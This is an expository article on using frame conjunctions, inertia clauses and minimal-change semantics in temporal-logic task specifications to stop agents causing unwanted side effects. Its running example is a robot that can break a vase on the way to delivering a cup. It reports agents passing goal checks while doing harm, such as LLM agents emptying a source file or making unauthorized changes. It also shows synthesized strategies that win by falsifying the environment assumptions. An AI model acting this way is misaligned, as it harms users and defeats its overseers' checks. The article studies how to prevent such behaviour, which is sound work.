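# Inertia and minimal-change constraints in temporal logic task specifications

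## Tasks written as temporal logic formulas, and what they leave open

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how the truth of statements changes over time, such as whether a condition always holds, eventually holds, or holds until something else happens. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) proposed it as a tool for proving computer programs correct and noted in passing that the same framework covers programs that control robots. Researchers in robotics and AI have since used it to write tasks as formulas, letting a planner or a learning algorithm find behaviour that makes the formula true.

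A temporal logic task formula specifies what the agent must achieve but leaves everything it does not mention unconstrained. A robot sent to fetch a cup can satisfy its formula even if it breaks a vase on the way. Inertia and minimal-change constraints are meant to prevent such side effects by limiting what else may change while the agent does its task.

### States, labels and traces

Suppose a robot must bring a cup from the kitchen to the study. A state is the complete condition of the robot's world at one moment, down to the grain of the floorboards. Formulas do not refer to states directly. They refer to propositions, statements that are true or false at each step, and somebody has to choose a finite set of these, the vocabulary, before writing any formula at all. The robot's vocabulary has seven:

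- `delivered`: the cup stands in the study and the robot has let go of it
- `at_kitchen` and `at_study`: the robot is in that room
- `holding`: the robot has the cup in its gripper
- `cup_in_kitchen`: the cup is in the kitchen, on the counter or in the gripper
- `door_open`: the door in the back passage is open
- `vase_intact`: the vase in the hall is whole

A labelling function $L$ connects the two levels by mapping each state $s$ to the set $L(s)$ of propositions true in it. Any proposition not in the set is false. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Kan, 2026) compares the labelling function to a set of event detectors. The comparison fits because a change that no proposition describes doesn't affect the label. If no proposition describes the floorboards, for example, two states that differ only in the floorboards get the same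 label.

A run of the robot through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$ produces a trace, the sequence $L(s_0)L(s_1)\cdots L(s_n)$. Every run here starts in the kitchen with the label {`at_kitchen`, `cup_in_kitchen`, `vase_intact`}.

### The operators of linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) takes propositions, the ordinary connectives (not, and, or, implies) and a few operators that look along the trace.

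| Formula | Reading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X p | p holds at the next step | `X holding`: one step from now the robot has the cup |
| F p | p holds now or at some later step | `F delivered`: the cup gets to the study sooner or later |
| G p | p holds now and at every later step | `G vase_intact`: the vase stays whole throughout |
| p U q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that | `cup_in_kitchen U holding`: the cup stays in the kitchen until the robot holds it |

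Pnueli's programs could run forever, but an errand ends, so the version that matters here is LTL on finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, give the exact clauses. For a trace $\pi$ with positions $0$ to $last$:

- $\pi, i \models p$ if and only if $p \in \pi(i)$
- $\pi, i \models \mathsf{X}\varphi$ if and only if $i < last$ and $\pi, i+1 \models \varphi$
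- $\pi, i \models \varphi \,\mathsf{U}\, \psi$ if and only if there is some $j$ with $i \le j \le last$ such that $\pi, j \models \psi$, and $\pi, k \models \varphi$ for every $k$ with $i \le k < j$

The other two operators are abbreviations. $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ stands for $true \,\mathsf{U}\, \varphi$, and $\mathsf{G}\varphi$ stands for $\neg\mathsf{F}\neg\varphi$. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0.

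On a finite trace, $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ is false at the last step whatever $\varphi$ is, because there is no next step. A formula that compares every step with the next one therefore tends to fail at the last step just because the trace ends. The weak next operator $\mathsf{WX}\varphi$, short for $\neg\mathsf{X}\neg\varphi$, avoids this because it is always true at the last step. De Giacomo and Vardi also point out that "always eventually $\varphi$" and "eventually always $\varphi$", which differ on infinite traces, both mean "$\varphi$ holds at the last step" on finite ones. They write $Last$ for $\neg\mathsf{X}\,true$, which is true only at the last step, so $\mathsf{F}(Last \wedge \varphi)$ requires $\varphi$ to hold at the end of the trace.

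### Path quantifiers

An LTL formula is true or false of one run. De Giacomo and Vardi observe that linear-time formalisms concern the runs that happen and cannot express which ones are possible. For example, an LTL formula cannot express "the door can still be closed", which may be true even if the robot never closes the door.

Computation tree logic (CTL) can quantify over possible futures. Zhang and Ding (2008) give its standard semantics in *CTL Model Update for System Modifications*. The model is a triple $(S, R, L)$ of states, a relation giving each state its possible successors, and a labelling function. The possible futures from any state form a tree, and a path is one infinite route through it. The quantifier A means "on every path from here" and E means "on at least one path from here". In CTL, each quantifier comes directly before a temporal operator, as in AG and EF. *“Sometimes”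 and “Not Never” Revisited*, by Emerson and Halpern, defines a richer language, CTL*, in which either quantifier may precede any linear-time formula.

If the robot may also stand still for as long as it likes, then in the starting state:

- `EF delivered` is true, since some path gets the cup to the study.
- `AF delivered` is false, because on one path the robot waits forever.
- `EG vase_intact` is true and `AG vase_intact` is false: the robot can spare the vase, and it can also break it.

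The formula `EF ¬door_open` is true after the robot opens the door, but `EF vase_intact` is false after the robot breaks the vase, because it has no action that can repair the vase.

### How planners and learners use the formula

A plan is a sequence of actions that takes the initial state through a sequence of states and so yields a trace. The plan solves the problem if the trace satisfies the formula. *When Automata Meet Streams* (Zaman and Neary, 2026), whose planner chooses robot motions along with high-level actions, follows the common practice of translating each formula into a finite automaton that reads the trace label by label. The trace satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton finishes in an accepting state. Some automata also have a rejecting sink, a state from which no accepting state can be reached, and the planner can abandon any partial plan that leads there. In the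 worst case the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but this hardly matters for formulas as short as the robot's.

The automaton for `F delivered` has two states, "not yet" and "done". It moves to "done" at the first label that contains `delivered` and stays there. The automaton for `G vase_intact` starts in an accepting state and moves to its rejecting sink at the first label without `vase_intact`.

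A reinforcement learner has to find out by trial how its actions change the world. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) defines the objective as the probability that a run under the learned policy satisfies the formula. To turn this into a reward signal, one method rewrites the formula after every label so that it expresses only what remains to be done, and gives a reward of 1 when nothing remains. For example, `F delivered` stays the same until a label contains `delivered`, then becomes *true*, and the learner receives the reward. This works only for tasks that a finite stretch of behaviour can complete. For the rest of LTL, Abate and colleagues describe learners that are rewarded for visiting accepting states of an automaton.

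The formulas in this literature are often similar to `F delivered`. One of Zhang and colleagues' robot tasks is to approach a toilet lid, then grasp it, then open it, written as three nested "eventually" operators. The formula has no term for anything else in the bathroom.

### Two routes to the study

The robot can reach the study by two routes. The short route takes 4 steps: the robot picks up the cup, crosses the hall (knocking the vase off its stand), enters the study, and puts the cup down. The long route takes 9: the robot picks up the cup, leaves by the back passage, goes up to the door, opens it, passes through, covers two more stretches of passage, enters the study, and puts the cup down. Beyond the door its wheels scratch the floor, but the vocabulary has no proposition for this. The robot leaves the door open, though it could close it with a tenth step.

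| Step | Label on the short route | Label on the long route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `at_kitchen`, `cup_in_kitchen`, `vase_intact` | `at_kitchen`, `cup_in_kitchen`, `vase_intact` |
| 1 | `at_kitchen`, `cup_in_kitchen`, `holding`, `vase_intact` | `at_kitchen`, `cup_in_kitchen`, `holding`, `vase_intact` |
| 2 | `holding` | `holding`, `vase_intact` |
| 3 | `at_study`, `holding` | `holding`, `vase_intact` |
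| 4 | `at_study`, `delivered` | `holding`, `door_open`, `vase_intact` |
| 5 to 7 | | `holding`, `door_open`, `vase_intact` |
| 8 | | `at_study`, `holding`, `door_open`, `vase_intact` |
| 9 | | `at_study`, `delivered`, `door_open`, `vase_intact` |

The task formula is `F delivered`, that is, $true \,\mathsf{U}\, delivered$. By the clause for U, a trace satisfies it if `delivered` appears in some label, since *true* places no constraint on the earlier labels. `delivered` appears at step 4 on the short route and at step 9 on the long route, so both traces satisfy the formula, and it does not distinguish between the routes. Deleting `vase_intact` from every label in the table, or adding it to every label, would not change this result.

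In practice, speed usually breaks the tie. Planners commonly look for the shortest or lowest-cost plan. Reinforcement learners commonly discount, so a reward $t$ steps away counts for only $\gamma^t$ of its value, with $\gamma$ a little below 1. If $\gamma = 0.95$ and the action that delivers the cup earns a reward of 1, the short route is worth $0.95^3 \approx 0.86$ at the start and the long one $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$. A learner that maximizes discounted reward therefore takes the short route and breaks the vase.

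Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a small test of the same conflict. An agent on a grid earns 50 points for reaching a goal cell and loses 1 point per step, and a box stands in its way. The shorter path pushes the box into a spot where it gets permanently stuck, while a longer one keeps it movable. A score hidden from the agent subtracts points if the box is stuck. The two learning algorithms they tested became good at earning the visible reward but did badly on the hidden scores in environments like this one. The designers expected this, since neither algorithm had any mechanism for handling the problem.

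### Side effects, and the trouble with listing them

A side effect is a change the agent brings about that the task formula does not require. It may be good, bad or neutral. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, uses essentially this definition and makes it precise for planning problems with a fixed vocabulary. A proposition counts as a side effect if its value after the plan differs from its value before, and the goal did not prescribe the new value. This definition is broad enough to include the robot's move from the kitchen to the study on both routes, and even the cup's leaving the kitchen, because the goal lists only `delivered`. It also includes the broken vase on the short route and the open door on the long one. It excludes `holding`, which is false at the start and again at the end.

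It also misses the scratched floor. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, a companion position paper by Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, therefore defines side effects as changes in the real world, which the planner's model may fail to represent. This wider definition is better for safety, and it counts the scratch as a side effect.

The vase example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which put the problem on the research agenda in its current form. Amodei, Olah and colleagues imagine a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. They argue that an objective concerning one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference about all the others, so an agent that optimizes it may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage. The designer wanted the robot to do the task "subject to common-sense constraints on the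 environment". They also expect side effects to be bad on average, because the existing state of a room or an office tends to reflect what people want. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements to support it.

The obvious repair is to add `G vase_intact` to the task formula. This works for one vase, and the robot takes the long route. Zaman and Neary illustrate their planner with a similar case, in which a robot arm carries blocks from one tray to another straight through a danger zone until the designers add a formula that keeps the blocks out of it. But this kind of fix requires the designers to think of each hazard. "It may not be feasible to identify and penalize every possible disruption," Amodei and colleagues write. Their other examples are a shorted electrical socket and damaged walls, and they note that the difficulty is related to the frame problem, an old problem in knowledge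 representation. Leike and colleagues call explicit lists of such constraints "labor-intensive and brittle". Klassen and colleagues explain why even a careful writer's list will be incomplete. The writer may not know that driving into a vase breaks it, may not know which propositions a machine-learned model contains, or may expect the system to fill in the obvious as a person would.

The same problem affects newer agents built on language models. They take their tasks in English, and the tests that grade them are often goal checks much like `F delivered`. In one example from *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an agent must append one file to another with a script that is safe to run twice. It meets this requirement by emptying the source file, and the task test passes. Frontier agents completed 95% of the benchmark's 150 coding tasks, but only 37% without the harm in question.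 The researchers chose tasks that tend to provoke such harm, so these results don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a closer estimate, based on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Of the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% also changed something the user had not authorized. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests that the agent should have asked about before acting. On the unambiguous tasks, the share was 4.1%.

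Each task in that second benchmark has a goal check and a separate list of changes the user has permitted, and nearly any other change counts as a violation. The list can be short, whereas listing every prohibited change would be an endless task. This approach depends, however, on every change passing through a known set of software tools and leaving a record.

Frame conjunctions apply the same reversal in temporal logic by adding to the task formula one inertia clause for each proposition it does not mention. Each clause requires its proposition to keep its value from each step to the next. Minimal-change semantics leaves the formula as it is and accepts a way of doing the task only if no other way changes less. Its measure of change comes from work on belief update, where Winslett's possible models approach, as Zhang and Ding summarize it, compares outcomes by the sets of propositions on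 which they differ from the starting point. Reachability clauses are more permissive. They let the robot change things as long as certain states or goals remain reachable, which requires path quantifiers. For example, `EF ¬door_open` is still true after the robot has opened the door, but `EF vase_intact` is false once the vase is broken.

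## Inertia as an assumption about the world and as a demand on the agent

The sentence "the vase stays as it was" can be a description, meaning that some action, such as opening a door, has no effect on the vase, or a demand that the robot leave the vase alone. Most of the work on inertia in logic concerns description. The formulas in that work look much like safety constraints, and a designer who uses one for the wrong purpose can end up with a specification that does not protect anything.

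### The frame problem

To plan, the robot has to predict the results of its actions. Suppose its designer writes down what each action changes, for example, that opening the door makes `door_open` true and crossing the hall makes `vase_intact` false. The designer knows that the vase is still whole after the robot opens the door, but the theory doesn't imply it, because it contains no premise about what opening the door leaves unchanged. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969 and called it the frame problem. They had tried to prove that a person who looks up a telephone number and dials it will get into conversation, and they had to add the premise that the person still has a telephone after looking up the number.

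Such premises are called frame axioms. They are usually written in the situation calculus, a logical language of McCarthy's in which a situation $s$ is a history of actions and $do(a,s)$ is the situation after one more action $a$. One frame axiom for the vase is

`vase_intact(s) → vase_intact(do(open_door, s))`

Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, puts the worst case at about $2 \cdot A \cdot F$ frame axioms for $A$ actions and $F$ fluents (the situation calculus term for facts that can change). The factor of 2 covers facts that stay true and facts that stay false. The robot has seven propositions and eight actions (pick up the cup, put it down, cross the hall, follow the passage for one stretch, open the door, close it, enter the study, wait), which makes 112 axioms. Nearly all of them are trivial, much like the example Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque give in *Reasoning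 about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, that an object keeps its colour when Canada elects a new prime minister. Someone still has to think of every axiom, and a program has to reason with them all.

STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971, gives each action an add list and a delete list. Whatever appears on neither list stays as it was, so STRIPS needs no frame axioms. The new state is $(s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a)$. When the robot crosses the hall with the cup, the delete list is `at_kitchen`, `cup_in_kitchen` and `vase_intact`, and the add list is empty, so only `holding` is left. `vase_intact` is on the delete list just as `at_kitchen` is, and nothing marks breaking the vase as unwelcome.

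### Reiter's default and his axioms

Raymond Reiter proposed a more general solution in 1980, the frame default:

$$\frac{R(x,s) \;:\; M\,R(x,f(x,s))}{R(x,f(x,s))}$$

The letter M means "it is consistent to assume". If $x$ has property $R$ in situation $s$, and it is consistent to assume that $x$ still has it after action $f$, the default lets us conclude that $x$ still has $R$. After the robot opens the door, nothing contradicts the assumption that the vase is whole, so we conclude that it is. After the robot crosses the hall, the known effect of crossing contradicts the assumption and blocks the default.

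This definition is circular, because what counts as "consistent" depends on everything that other defaults imply. Lifschitz explains Reiter's solution in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, which is to guess a set $E$ of conclusions, apply exactly those defaults whose assumptions are consistent with $E$, and accept $E$ if the result is $E$ again.

For years nobody tried Reiter's default on a real domain, and a related idea failed. McCarthy had proposed minimizing "abnormal" changes, those that break the rule that things stay as they are. In the Yale Shooting example, somebody loads a gun, waits, and shoots at Fred, who should die. But McCarthy's theory also allows a story in which the gun mysteriously unloads itself and Fred survives. That story swaps one abnormal change for another, so minimization does not rule it out. Lifschitz points out that the critics never tested Reiter's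 own default, which later worked well in logic programming. For example, the RCS/USA Advisor, a 2001 program by Texas Tech University and United Space Alliance, uses it to carry the value on a wire from one time step to the next. Lifschitz (2012), in *Logic Programming Solution to the Frame Problem*, shows the rule from the program's code.

Reiter's later solution needs no defaults. It assumes that the designer has listed every way in which an action can change a fluent $F$. Let $\gamma_F^+$ be the condition under which action $a$ makes $F$ true, and $\gamma_F^-$ the condition under which it makes $F$ false. The successor state axiom for $F$ is then

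$$F(do(a,s)) \leftrightarrow \gamma_F^+(a,s) \vee \big(F(s) \wedge \neg\gamma_F^-(a,s)\big)$$

Bacchus and colleagues work this out for a fluent *Broken*. An object is broken after an action if the action was dropping it while it was fragile or exploding a bomb next to it, or if it was broken already and the action was not a repair. The robot's vase is simpler. No action repairs it, so $\gamma^+$ is never true, and only crossing the hall breaks it:

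`vase_intact(do(a, s)) ↔ vase_intact(s) ∧ a ≠ cross_hall`

This one axiom replaces 15 frame axioms, seven for a whole vase that stays whole and eight for a broken vase that stays broken. The robot needs seven successor state axioms in all, plus eight axioms stating when each action is possible.

The assumption of a complete list is strong, and it fails when effects follow indirectly from other effects. If Bob enters a room with a phone in his hand, for example, the phone is then in the room too. The robot's cup leaves the kitchen in the same way, and the designer has to write that into the axiom for `cup_in_kitchen`. The axioms also save more writing than computing. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, credits them with solving the representational part of the frame problem, but not the inferential part, which is the work of carrying unchanged facts forward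 from one situation to the next. There are other solutions in ordinary logic, such as the relation that Castilho, Gasquet and Herzig (1999) use in *Formalizing action and change in modal logic I* to record which facts depend on which actions.

### Inertia as a default in temporal logic

An LTL formula accepts every trace that satisfies it, including traces in which the vase breaks for no reason. Temporal equilibrium logic keeps the syntax of LTL, with added operators for the past, but accepts only those traces in which every true proposition has a justification. Aguado, Cabalar and colleagues (2023), in *Linear-Time Temporal Answer Set Programming*, illustrate it with an inertia rule for a loaded gun. The same rule for the vase is

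`G(Y vase_intact ∧ ¬shatters → vase_intact)`

Here Y means "at the previous step" and is false at step 0. The new proposition `shatters` is true at the step where the vase breaks. If the vase was whole at the previous step and does not shatter now, it is whole now.

The semantics uses two traces of equal length, $H$ and $T$, with $H_i \subseteq T_i$ at every step $i$. A proposition in $T_i$ is assumed at step $i$, and one in $H_i$ is also proven. An implication must hold both for the pair $(H,T)$ and for $(T,T)$. A negation such as `¬shatters` holds only if `shatters` is not even assumed. $T$ is a temporal stable model if $(T,T)$ satisfies all the formulas and no $(H,T)$ with a strictly smaller $H$ does. So in a stable model, the formulas prove everything that $T$ assumes.

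Take the inertia rule, the fact that the vase is whole at step 0, and traces of three steps.

- In the trace {`vase_intact`}{`vase_intact`}{`vase_intact`}, nothing can be dropped from $H$. The initial fact protects step 0. If `vase_intact` is missing from a later step, then at the earliest such step the vase was provably whole one step before and `shatters` is not assumed, so the rule fails. The trace is stable.
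- The trace {`vase_intact`}{`shatters`}{} also satisfies both formulas. But $H$ can drop `shatters` and the formulas still hold, because `shatters` remains assumed in $T$ and the inertia rule does not apply at that step. The trace is not stable, since nothing justifies the shattering.

To model the robot's actions, we add a proposition for each action, true at the step where the robot takes it, and a rule that crossing the hall shatters the vase at the next step, `G(Y cross_hall → shatters)`. If the robot crosses at step 1, the only stable model of three steps is {`vase_intact`}{`vase_intact`, `cross_hall`}{`shatters`}. `G vase_intact` followed from the formulas before these additions, but it no longer does. The logic is therefore non-monotonic, meaning that new premises can remove old conclusions.

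The preference for an undisturbed vase comes from the choice of models, not from the inertia rule itself. Adding `G(p ∨ ¬p)` for every proposition `p` removes the need to justify any of them, and Aguado and colleagues show that the logic then collapses into LTL. The connection to Reiter's default is close. In *Applications of Intuitionistic Temporal Logic to Temporal Answer Set Programming*, Cabalar, Diéguez and colleagues (2026) prove that a fixpoint definition similar to those used for default logic gives exactly the same models.

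Framed temporal logic programming reaches a similar default from a different starting point. In the language Tempura, a program is a temporal formula, and running the program means building a trace that satisfies the formula. *An Extended Interval Temporal Logic and a Framing Technique* (Duan, 1996) begins with a program that sets $x$ to 1, then sets $y$ to 2, then sets $y$ to $x+y$. A programmer expects $y$ to end up as 3, but the formula fixes $x$ only in the first state, so the final value of $y$ could be anything.

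Duan's operator $frame(x)$ repairs this by keeping the old value of $x$ wherever the program does not assign a new one. Each assignment to $x$ also makes a flag, $af(x)$, true. At every state after the first, $frame(x)$ requires $x$ to equal its previous value if $af(x)$ is false.

A program lists only the assignments that happen, so where there is no assignment, the flag may be true or false. The program "$x$ is 1 and $frame(x)$", run over two states, therefore has four models. In two of them, the flag is true in the second state for no reason and $x$ has no value there. Duan keeps only the minimal model, in which no flag is true without need and $x$ is 1 in both states. This makes the semantics nonmonotonic. If the program also assigns 2 to $x$ in the second state, the conclusion that $x$ is 1 there no longer holds. Duan also proves that two programs with the same minimal models can stop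 being equivalent when each is joined to the same third program. This would be a real nuisance for designers, who usually build task formulas by joining clauses.

Duan also considers a simpler clause that requires $x$ to keep the same value from each state to the next. He rejects it because it blocks communication between processes. If $x$ starts at 0 and one process waits for it to become 1, that process waits forever, since no other process can change $x$. This is a defect in programming, but a designer who wants to protect a vase needs such a clause.

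### Why a default does not restrain the agent

A description of inertia is false unless it allows for every change that actions cause. Each of the devices above therefore has a place for exceptions: the delete list, the blocked default, $\gamma^-$, `shatters`, the assignment flag. The agent chooses the actions, so it can bring about any exception that its actions cause.

Suppose a planner uses the temporal equilibrium rules for the vase. The designer adds `G(p ∨ ¬p)` for each action proposition so that actions need no justification and the planner can choose them freely. Every possible sequence of actions then has its own stable model, including the sequence for the short route. In the short route's model, the vase breaks at step 2, the cup arrives at step 4, and `F delivered` is true. The default correctly predicts the broken vase, but it does not determine whether the robot should break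 it.

The successor state axiom also allows both the short route and the long one. On the short route, the vase is whole at step 1, the robot crosses the hall, and the vase is broken at step 2, just as the axiom requires. Because the axiom correctly describes the world, every possible run satisfies it, but a constraint restricts the robot only if some possible run violates it. A preference for fewer changes could still restrain the robot if it compared different choices of action, as minimal-change semantics does.

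### Assumptions and guarantees

The difference matters most in synthesis, where a program computes a strategy for the agent from a formula. The agent and its environment take turns setting the propositions they control, and the formula is realizable if some strategy of the agent makes it true whatever the environment does. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) divides a specification into assumptions about the environment, which set the scope in which the system must work, and guarantees, which define correct behaviour within that scope. The usual formula is an implication from the assumptions to the guarantees.

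Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith (2018), in *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures*, write planning problems in this form:

$$(\text{initial state} \wedge \text{effects}) \rightarrow (\text{preconditions} \wedge \text{goal})$$

The agent controls its actions and the environment controls all the facts. `vase_intact` therefore belongs to the environment even when the robot breaks the vase, which makes it easy to treat every formula about the vase as an assumption. In an example about a robot vacuum cleaner, Camacho and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that a clean room stays clean. This assumption is harmless in their example, but it means that no strategy can count as tracking dirt back in.

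The formula `G(vase_intact → WX vase_intact)` keeps an intact vase intact. It is half of the inertia clause for the vase; the other half, which keeps a broken vase broken, does not matter here. The formula's effect depends on where the designer puts it in the specification.

| Assumptions about the vase | Guarantees besides delivery | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A whole vase stays whole | The vase is always whole | The short route passes, and the vase breaks |
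| A whole vase stays whole; crossing the hall breaks it | The vase is always whole | The robot can win without delivering the cup |
| A whole vase stays whole unless the robot crosses the hall | A whole vase stays whole | The robot has to take the long route |

Suppose the designer does not know that crossing the hall breaks the vase, and puts the inertia clause among the assumptions. The vase is whole at step 0, and the clause implies that it stays whole at every later step. The guarantee `G vase_intact` then follows from the assumptions whatever the robot does, so it does not rule out the short route across the hall. *LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties* (2023) notes that an agent uses its knowledge of the environment to its advantage, and here the supposed knowledge is that the hall is safe. When the real vase breaks, the assumption becomes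 false. The run still satisfies the specification, because an implication with a false antecedent is true.

**Contradictory assumptions.** Suppose instead that the designer does list the broken vase as an effect of crossing, but leaves the clause among the assumptions. Once the robot crosses, the environment would have to make the vase both whole and broken. It cannot, so an assumption fails and the robot wins by default. The robot could cross the hall empty-handed at step 0 and stop at step 1. Camacho and colleagues found a similar loophole in their vacuum example, where the robot may not clean a room while the cat is in it. They added the assumption that the cat eventually leaves each room, but the robot could then win by stopping after one step, before the cat had time to leave. They fixed this by evaluating the assumptions over an infinite trace, so that the robot cannot falsify them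 by stopping early. That does not help with the vase, because crossing the hall falsifies the assumptions on an infinite trace as well.

To catch the contradiction, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018), in *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions*, accept a formula as an assumption only if the environment has a strategy that makes it true whatever the agent does. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) computes assumptions that meet the same condition, and *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) calls them "ensurable". For such assumptions, Aminof and colleagues prove that the agent has a strategy for its goal exactly when it has one for the implication, so synthesizers can keep using the implication. Testing an LTL assumption takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) computes the positions from which the system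 can falsify its safety assumptions. With the contradictory vase assumptions, these include the robot's starting position. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) instead places a requirement on the system, which should never prevent the environment from fulfilling the assumptions.

The assumption that the vase is unbreakable passes this test, because an environment that keeps the vase whole whatever the robot does is consistent. The assumption is still false of this hall, and a designer can find that out only by checking the model against the world.

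**A demand on the robot.** The remaining option is to put the successor state axiom among the assumptions and the inertia clause among the guarantees. In LTL the axiom is

`G(X true → (X vase_intact ↔ vase_intact ∧ ¬cross_hall))`

where `X true` means that there is a next step. On the short route the assumptions hold, but the vase is whole at step 1 and broken at step 2. The guarantee is false, and so is the implication. On the long route both are true. The way the two formulas combine is easy to trace. Whenever the vase is whole and there is a next step, the guarantee requires `X vase_intact`. By the axiom, `X vase_intact` requires `¬cross_hall`. Together they forbid the robot to cross the hall while the vase is whole, though neither formula does so alone.

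The guarantee also needs the axiom because, without a description of how the vase behaves, the environment could break it at any moment and no strategy could guarantee its safety. A workable specification therefore includes inertia both as an assumption about the vase, with its exception, and as a demand on the agent, without that exception.

The two kinds of mistake also differ in how easily a designer notices them. If somebody blocks the back passage and the inertia clause is a guarantee, the specification becomes unrealizable. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* explains that synthesis tools detect this and may return a counterexample. The designer can then decide whether getting the cup is worth losing the vase. If the clause is an assumption, the synthesizer reports success and produces a strategy that sends the robot through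 the hall.

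## Conjunctions stating that unmentioned propositions keep their values

The guarantee that keeps the robot out of the hall concerns one vase, and someone had to think of the vase to write it. The frame conjunction instead contains an inertia clause for every proposition that the task formula does not mention, so a program can generate it without information about what the propositions mean.

Let $P$ be the vocabulary, $\varphi$ the task formula and $M$ the set of propositions that occur in $\varphi$. The agent then has to satisfy

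$$\varphi \;\wedge \bigwedge_{p \,\in\, P \setminus M} \mathsf{G}(p \leftrightarrow \mathsf{X}p)$$

Here $M$ is the exemption set, the propositions that the constraint lets vary. For `F delivered`, $M$ contains only `delivered`, and each of the other six propositions gets a clause.

### Inertia over a whole run is constancy

On infinite traces, the inertia clause $\mathsf{G}(p \leftrightarrow \mathsf{X}p)$ is equivalent to $(\mathsf{G}p) \vee (\mathsf{G}\neg p)$. If $p$ is true at every step or false at every step, then $p$ and $\mathsf{X}p$ always have the same value, so the clause holds. Conversely, suppose the clause holds. If $p$ is true at step 0, then it is true at step 1 and, by induction, at every step, which is $\mathsf{G}p$. If $p$ is false at step 0, the same argument gives $\mathsf{G}\neg p$.

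So although the clause only compares neighbouring steps, it rules out any change at all, including a change that the robot later reverses. (A restoration clause, which compares only the end of the run with the start, would accept the reversed change.)

The robot's known initial label determines which half of each disjunction applies, so the frame conjunction for `F delivered` reduces to a list of values to hold fixed. The table gives the first step at which each route changes one of these values.

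| Proposition | Value to hold | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| `holding` | false | step 1 | step 1 |
| `at_kitchen` | true | step 2 | step 2 |
| `cup_in_kitchen` | true | step 2 | step 2 |
| `vase_intact` | true | step 2 | never |
| `at_study` | false | step 3 | step 8 |
| `door_open` | false | never | step 4 |

The conjunction rules out breaking the vase, but it also forbids the robot to pick up the cup, so the task becomes impossible. The designer has to enlarge the exemption set, and how to do that well is a separate problem. If the set contains every proposition except `vase_intact`, the long route satisfies the specification and the short one violates it. If the designer then adds a proposition for each of fifty other objects in the house, the conjunction covers all fifty without the designer having to write a clause for any of them.

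Checking the conjunction takes little computation. If the initial label is known, the automaton has two states, an accepting one for "nothing has changed yet" and a rejecting sink, however many propositions the conjunction covers. If the initial label is not known in advance, the automaton must store it, which takes $2^k$ states for $k$ propositions, plus a start state and the sink.

### The last step of a finite trace

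The robot's errand ends, so its trace is finite, and on a finite trace the formula above is equivalent to $\mathsf{G}\neg p$. At the last step $\mathsf{X}p$ is false, so $p \leftrightarrow \mathsf{X}p$ requires $p$ to be false there, and every earlier step must agree with the last. When $p$ is `vase_intact`, a run in which the vase stays whole violates the formula, and a run in which it is broken from start to finish satisfies it.

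Putting the weak next operator in the same place reverses the error. $\mathsf{WX}p$ is always true at the last step, so $\mathsf{G}(p \leftrightarrow \mathsf{WX}p)$ requires $p$ to be true there and therefore everywhere. A closed door that stays closed would violate it. The weak operator has to go into each direction separately:

$$\mathsf{G}\big((p \rightarrow \mathsf{WX}p) \wedge (\neg p \rightarrow \mathsf{WX}\neg p)\big)$$

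At the last step, both implications are true whatever the value of $p$. An equivalent form is `G(X true → (p ↔ X p))`, which requires $p$ to keep its value only where there is a next step.

| Formula, with p = `vase_intact` | Whole throughout | Broken throughout | Breaks on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| `G(p ↔ X p)` | false | true | false |
| `G(p ↔ WX p)` | true | false | false |
| `G(X true → (p ↔ X p))` | true | true | false |

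All three formulas reject the run in which the vase breaks, so a designer who tests only that case won't notice the mistake. The third formula is equivalent to $(\mathsf{G}p) \vee (\mathsf{G}\neg p)$ on finite traces too, by the same induction, which now stops at the last step.

### Changes that only certain actions may cause

Constancy is often too strict, and a designer may prefer to let $p$ change only when an action $a$ occurs:

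`G(X true ∧ ¬a → (p ↔ X p))`

As before, the proposition for an action is true at the step where the robot takes it, and its effect appears one step later. By the induction above, $p$ is constant on every stretch of the run without $a$, so if $a$ occurs $k$ times, $p$ changes at most $k$ times. For a list of permitted actions, such as $a$ and $b$, the clause uses `¬a ∧ ¬b` in place of `¬a`. If the list is empty, the clause is the ordinary inertia clause.

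Suppose the clause for `door_open` allows only `open_door` and `close_door` to change its value. None of the robot's other six actions moves the door, so every possible run satisfies the clause, and it only describes the world. To restrict the robot, the list of allowed actions must omit one that could change the proposition. If the robot could also force the door with its bumper, this clause would forbid that while still allowing the handle. If the list contained only `close_door`, the robot could never open the door, and the long route would fail.

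A designer can also restrict change in only one direction. `G(¬door_open → WX ¬door_open)` lets the robot close an open door but not open a closed one. Castilho and colleagues draw the same distinction in their modal logic of action, where the dependence relation connects actions to literals (propositions or their negations) rather than just propositions.

### UNCHANGED in TLA+ and Ξ in Z

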